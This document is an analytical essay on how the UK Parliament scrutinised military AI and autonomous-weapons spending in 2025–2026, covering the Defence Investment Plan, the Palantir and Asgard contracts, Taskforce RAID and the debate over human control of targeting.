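Peers held their full debate on the review more than six weeks after ministers had accepted its recommendations. Robertson, who had led the review, opened the debate. Hansard's *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) lists 42 speakers. On a rough count, about a dozen mentioned AI, autonomy or the targeting web, mostly in a sentence or two, and these mentions probably took up less than a twentieth of the debate. More than half of the speakers raised defence spending, and many spoke about readiness, the reserves or nuclear weapons.

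Baroness Goldie, a Conservative former defence minister, quoted the reviewers' sentence about systems "making decisions at machine-speed". She found it refreshing because it supported her view that counting soldiers was a poor way to measure an army. She did not discuss which decisions the systems would make. Lord Skidelsky, who thought the reviewers had greatly exaggerated the Russian threat, argued that new technological dangers called for international co-operation rather than "a nuclear or an AI arms race".

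Lord Stevens admired the ambition of having a first version of the web within a year and asked what it would take. He said the Americans had worked on the same problem for 20 years and still could not connect a naval vessel in real time to all the air force jets that might be in the same battle. Pollard's answer about the underlying platform that October suggests Stevens's doubt was reasonable.

Clement-Jones could not attend, so Smith put one of his questions for him. She asked what thought the government had given to ensuring there was "always a human in the chain" if Britain had autonomous weapons. This wording is looser than requiring a person to approve each attack, because an officer who sets a weapon's limits before a mission is also in the chain. A minister could therefore give that assurance without going beyond existing policy.

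Other peers wanted a continuing role for Parliament. Lord De Mauley, chair of the Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, asked how the minister would keep Parliament informed about progress. Lord Purvis, a Liberal Democrat, asked for regular updates and more openness about procurement. Coaker began his reply with defence spending. He then said that the country needed more drones, but that the MOD had to balance them against tanks, aircraft and ships in the investment plan it would publish that autumn.

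### The defence readiness bill

The reviewers proposed a defence readiness bill that could have put outside scrutiny into law. Its main purpose was to give the government reserve powers to mobilise industry and the reserve forces if a crisis turned into a war, but it would also "facilitate external scrutiny of UK warfighting readiness". Lord Harris, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, told the Lords that the bill would make annual reporting on readiness compulsory.

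Robertson had supported something similar at the June hearing, where he saw no reason why the Defence Committee should not receive regular readiness reports from the defence secretary. Derek Twigg welcomed this and said the MOD had denied the committee that opportunity "time and time again". A legal duty to report would be more dependable than leaving the decision to ministers.

When Harris asked for a date, Coaker said the government would introduce the bill "when parliamentary time allows", which he admitted was the traditional phrase to use "when you do not really know". Ministers were still consulting on the bill in July 2025.

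Even if the bill the reviewers outlined became law, it would allow only indirect scrutiny of procurement. A readiness report might show that the Army had too few drones or too little ammunition, and MPs could then ask why. But the report would describe the results of earlier purchases, not contracts the MOD was about to sign. It might also omit human control of weapons, since a weapon can be ready for war and still leave its operators too little time to stop a mistaken attack. The reviewers' summary also referred to "external" scrutiny, which an independent body could carry out instead of Parliament.

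### Speed and scrutiny

The case for letting ministers and officials decide without waiting for Parliament rests largely on the war in Ukraine. The Strategic Defence Review says that innovation now happens in days and weeks, and Barrons warned MPs against filling a warehouse with drones that were going out of date. He said the MOD worried so much about misspending public money that its controls "mean that almost nothing ever happens". Requiring a committee's approval would add another control, and without it ministers would still have to answer for their choices afterwards.

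The faster the MOD buys weapons, the less useful it is to scrutinise the purchases afterwards. By the time auditors examine a contract signed within three months, the forces may already have used the weapon and changed its software several times. Early scrutiny matters most for the targeting web, where one decision about who approves an attack could affect every connected weapon.

The argument from speed is convincing for a small order of drones but much weaker for the digital targeting web, which had a budget of more than £1 billion and a delivery date in 2027. A committee could have examined the rules for using it while engineers built the first version. The government also found time to consult the Treasury and other departments during the twelve weeks between the reviewers' final version and its publication, a stage Robertson thought could have been quicker. Ministers could have used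 those weeks to brief the Defence Committee in private, as the MOD had done for the Lords committee on AI weapons.

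## Spending, contracts and ministers' statements in 2026

### The Palantir agreement

On 30 December 2025 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) signed a three-year, £240.6 million agreement, running from April 2026, with Palantir, an American company whose software combines and analyses large amounts of data. In the ministry's notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*, officials justified awarding the contract without competition by saying that, for technical reasons, only one supplier could meet its needs. Three months earlier the government had reached a wider deal with Palantir. According to TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal*, this allowed the company to run part of its European defence work from Britain.

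The UK Ministry of Defence decided on the contract award on 17 December, then waited eight working days, a standstill period in which other suppliers can object. It signed the contract on the day the period ended. MPs have no formal role in this procedure.

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked the MOD written questions about the contract. Luke Pollard, by then the minister for defence readiness and industry, confirmed that the MOD had made a direct award under the Procurement Act 2023. UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award* reported that he cited the lack of viable alternatives and the need to stay compatible with existing systems. The MOD offered a redacted copy of the contract to anyone who asked, starting 90 days after the award. An MP could therefore have asked for one in the second half of March, long after the MOD had signed the agreement and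 shortly before it took effect.

Ministers disclosed the price, the dates and the legal reason for the award. The questions did not change the award, and Pollard's reason suggests they had little chance of doing so. This was a follow-on agreement for software the MOD already used for purposes including "live operational decision making". James Black of RAND Europe had warned MPs in 2024 that software could lock the department in to one supplier. If compatibility now rules out competition, Parliament's best chance to influence the choice came when the MOD first adopted the software, years before the price reached £240 million.

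### The 26 companies

In mid-January 2026 the MOD published a notice naming 26 companies that could supply software for Asgard, the Army's programme for finding and striking targets faster. The companies are to work on the "decide" stage, between detecting a target and attacking it. They include the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing, older defence contractors such as QinetiQ and Leonardo, and general suppliers such as BT and Deloitte. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) credits Drone Wars UK with spotting the notice.

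Unlike Palantir, these firms had to compete. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025) notice invited bids in August 2025, so MPs had about five months to ask what the Army wanted the software to do. The winners received places on a framework, a list of approved suppliers from which the MOD can buy later. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD), UK6 Contract Award Notification (CAN)* provides for reopening the framework to new bids.

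The value of all this is hard to establish. UK Defence Journal's *MOD sets out £900m framework for AI decision tools* gave up to £900 million over four years, while *UK opens GBP180m Asgard competition to suppliers*, from the organisers of the London arms fair DSEI, gave £180 million for the same period. The larger sum may be the most the MOD could spend through the framework and the smaller one what the Army expected to spend, but neither report explains the difference. The Defence Investment Plan later allotted Asgard £370 million over four years.

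The MOD makes the actual purchases one at a time. In March 2026, for example, it used the framework to award Rowden Technologies £4.27 million for help with design and systems integration, according to D3 Tenders' *Design Systems Intrgation Partner (DSIP)* (2026). Such notices are public, but an MP who wanted to know how Asgard was developing would have to find each one and piece them together, and none of the purchases would come before the Commons for approval.

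### The Defence Investment Plan

The government had promised the Defence Investment Plan, which sets out the money for the SDR, for autumn 2025. On 24 March, the Conservatives moved a motion regretting that it had still not appeared (Hansard, 2026). In June the defence secretary, John Healey, resigned because he thought the funding on offer was too low. His successor, Dan Jarvis, presented the plan to the Commons on 30 June, about two weeks after taking the job.

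MPs got better notice of the plan than they had for the Strategic Defence Review. Members of the Defence Committee saw it in advance, and at least one other MP read it that morning in a reading room. But ministers brought forward the bill authorising the current year's spending on the same day, so MPs had very little time to compare it with the plan.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) commits £298 billion over four years, including more than £5 billion for autonomous systems. The UK government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* had put the figure for autonomous systems at more than £4 billion in 2025. Jarvis called the new sum the country's largest ever investment in drone warfare, but it covers much more than armed drones. The biggest items are at least £1.3 billion for a partly uncrewed fleet and £1.1 billion for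 hunting mines. Spending on weapons includes £220 million for up to 24 armed drones to fly alongside Apache helicopters by 2030, at least £210 million for long-range attack drones and £300 million to start work on autonomous jets.

The Digital Targeting Web receives £1.8 billion over the four years, compared with about £1 billion announced in 2025. The SDR had called for the web to be delivered in 2027, but the plan schedules its "full operating capability" for between 2030 and 2035. A first usable version of the secret cloud it depends on was still due later in 2026.

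The plan also goes some way towards the annual AI figure that the MOD had told the Lords it could not easily produce. Its breakdown of spending on new technology includes these two categories:

| Financial year | Planned for AI and autonomy | Planned for uncrewed systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | £380m | £330m |
| 2027–28 | £700m | £340m |
| 2028–29 | £1.2bn | £220m |
| 2029–30 | £1.3bn | £160m |

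This gives MPs more information, so they can now ask each year whether the MOD spent what it said it would. But the figure is not the one the Lords wanted, because it combines AI with autonomy, does not define the boundary between autonomy and uncrewed systems, and records planned rather than actual spending. The MOD also writes that its investment in AI will be "much larger than specific AI programmes", because AI is built into so much else. The programmes the plan lists under AI alone total only £300 million over four years.

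The MOD must report to Parliament every year before the summer recess on progress and on changes to the plan, starting by July 2027. Some spending is too sensitive to appear in the plan. The MOD promises to brief "the appropriate bodies" on this spending, and names the National Audit Office but no committee of MPs.

### What MPs and peers did with the plan

Dhesi, the Defence Committee's chair, told Jarvis that the plan contained less detail than the old equipment plans. It had no full ten-year breakdown and did not separate the costs of buying and supporting equipment. He asked when his committee would receive the full details "so that effective parliamentary scrutiny can be undertaken". Hansard's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) records that Jarvis promised to work closely with him but gave no date. Jarvis was more definite with Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, and offered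 to send Pollard to her committee the following week.

Al Carns, who had been armed forces minister until that month, asked what percentage of the defence budget was going on uncrewed systems. Jarvis did not give a figure, but said he knew Carns had a particular percentage in mind and would be keen to discuss it. Most of the questions were about the size of the budget, housing or jobs in members' constituencies, and nobody asked how people would control the AI weapons.

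The Lords also talked mainly about money on 1 July, and one peer complained that there had been "far less debate about how the money is being spent". Lord Coaker, the defence minister in the Lords, said the greater emphasis on autonomy and AI in the final version mattered to him as much as the total, according to Hansard.

That change of emphasis is the clearest case in 2026 of a change in what the MOD would buy. After Healey's resignation, Jarvis obtained £1.5 billion more and moved a further £1 billion within the plan towards newer ways of fighting. Pressure from MPs may have helped, but ministers negotiated the changes among themselves, and Parliament saw them only once they were final.

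### Taskforce RAID

In June 2026, the MOD announced Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery) to get AI to the armed forces quickly, in "sprints" of six to nine months. It will work on automated planning, swarms of uncrewed systems, intelligence analysis, and operations where an enemy is jamming signals. The plan gives it a protected budget of £100 million over four years.

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) writes that the taskforce has "permissions and operating freedoms" that will let it keep up with the technology, but does not list them. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) quotes a more specific description, that ministers granted it "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", but this does not identify the controls either. Letting a small team sign contracts without the usual layers of approval is a modest risk when it spends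 an average of £25 million a year. Relaxing the MOD's rules on dependable AI for a team that works on swarms would be far more serious. There is no evidence that ministers have done this, but Parliament would need to see the list of exemptions to be sure. Ministers could not lawfully waive an Article 36 review of a new weapon, because a treaty requires it.

The taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff. The Defence Committee had asked in January 2025 for the Chief to lead on military AI, and MPs now have a senior person to question about at least this part of it. They will need to ask their questions quickly, because a sprint could begin and end between two of the MOD's annual reports.

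### What Al Carns said in Riga

In late May 2026, Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times after a drone industry summit in Riga that there must always be a human in the loop. But he added that the forces needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop" where necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not care about having one. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. Carns did not go that far. He maintained that his views fitted existing policy and said of the rules on autonomous weapons that "we'll stick to them".

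Given what the government means by "fully autonomous", Carns's remark is compatible with Minto's assurance in 2024 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, though it sounds like a retreat. The government had declined to adopt an official definition, but in a 2024 submission to the United Nations it described such weapons as those that operate "without context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability.

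On that reading, a missile that picks its own target need not count as fully autonomous if the MOD considers that people were suitably involved at an earlier stage. The assurance therefore rules out only weapons whose human involvement the MOD itself judges inadequate, and does not guarantee that a person will approve each attack. Carns said that some British missiles could already fly forward, "identify targets and strike them". Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, but that doing so could put heavy pressure on the law governing responsibility and civilian protection.

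Carns was talking to a journalist abroad, so no MP could follow up at the time. MPs had their best opportunity on 30 June, when he was in the Chamber as his former department announced billions for autonomous systems, but nobody raised his remarks.

### The regulatory review, the ethics panel and the Armed Forces Bill

The Financial Times also reported that in February 2026 the government had begun reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, saying the rules must be "fit for the current era of threat". The review could cover the law on who may authorise an attack, or more ordinary rules on where the forces can test and operate drones. The Defence Investment Plan suggests the latter. It gives the new Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon a leading role on regulation and describes the aim as "a regulatory pathway for defence innovation". Such changes could still affect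 human control, for instance if they shortened the testing a weapon must pass. The plan's sections on autonomy and AI do not mention human control.

The plan promises a new strategic approach to AI and "clear policy frameworks" on dependable and responsible use, but gives no date for either. The MOD has committed the money before publishing those frameworks.

Drone Wars UK reports that the MOD has also replaced the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which had advised it since 2021, with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and comments that experts are apparently "preferred to ethics". That may be unfair, since an expert group could include ethicists and the old panel had no power to stop anything. But Parliament could lose a record of the advice, because the government had agreed to publish the old panel's minutes. The plan mentions the new group only as a way of "drawing on external expertise", and does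 not say who belongs to it or whether it will publish minutes.

The Armed Forces Bill, introduced in January, gave members a stronger way to press ministers than any of these debates. Ministers would have had to accept an amendment requiring human approval of attacks, or a report to Parliament on autonomous weapons, or else defeat it in a vote. It is unconfirmed whether any member moved one. The measures in the bill that the MOD highlights in its plan are about recalling former service personnel. Coaker told peers on 1 July that the bill would reach them the following Monday, and invited those who had not been able to speak to raise the investment plan then. The Lords also scheduled a debate on the future of the armed forces for 16 July, but the House of Lords Library (2026) lists it as another motion only to "take note".

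The Defence Committee heard more useful evidence that month from Barrons, the SDR's co-author. He said that the AI managing the Digital Targeting Web's data would be "supervised by clever people", and that the web's uses would include "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems". The SDR had not described the web's uses so plainly. However, Barrons has left the Army and was not speaking for the MOD. The MOD has not yet explained how much time the supervisors would have.

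### Speed and its critics

The government argues that Britain will lose if it moves slowly. The investment plan says that "speed is decisive" and that victory will go to whoever gets new technology to the forces first. Lord Kerr, a former head of the Treasury's defence division, told the Lords that a model of drone in Ukraine now lasts less than three weeks. Jarvis, in *Defence Investment Plan*, said it would be "reckless to ignore the lessons from Ukraine", but added that Britain also has other duties as a nuclear power and NATO member.

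Kerr's example is good evidence for buying and updating drones quickly, but much weaker evidence about how quickly the forces should choose what to hit. Yet Jarvis recommended the targeting web to MPs because it would cut the time from decision to strike. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting "significantly erodes human oversight" and would inevitably kill more civilians.

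His main evidence is the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which Drone Wars UK says killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military site, but a wall had separated it from the rest for at least nine years. Drone Wars UK, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that American planners reassessed more than a thousand potential targets in days instead of weeks or months. Some of them expected Maven, Palantir's AI targeting system, to flag outdated information. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

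"Inevitably" is too strong, because the number of civilians killed depends on both the number of strikes and the error rate, which better analysis could lower. But Minab is a hard case for advocates of speed, because a school does not move and nothing about this target required a quick decision. The hurry came from the length of the target list. People approved the targets, but their approval was not a sufficient safeguard. The argument for speed is much stronger when a ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile. A policy that relies on "context" should distinguish between these situations, but the MOD has not published how it would do so.

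Andy Burnham, who succeeded Sir Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer, has continued in the same direction. On 24 August, when Parliament does not normally sit, he signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, accept that AI brings military advantages but want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use it. Their proposals would not slow the weapons that have caused most of the argument. The armed drones for the Apaches are due by 2030 and the first autonomous jet is not expected to fly much before then, so there are several years to decide what these weapons may do without human approval.
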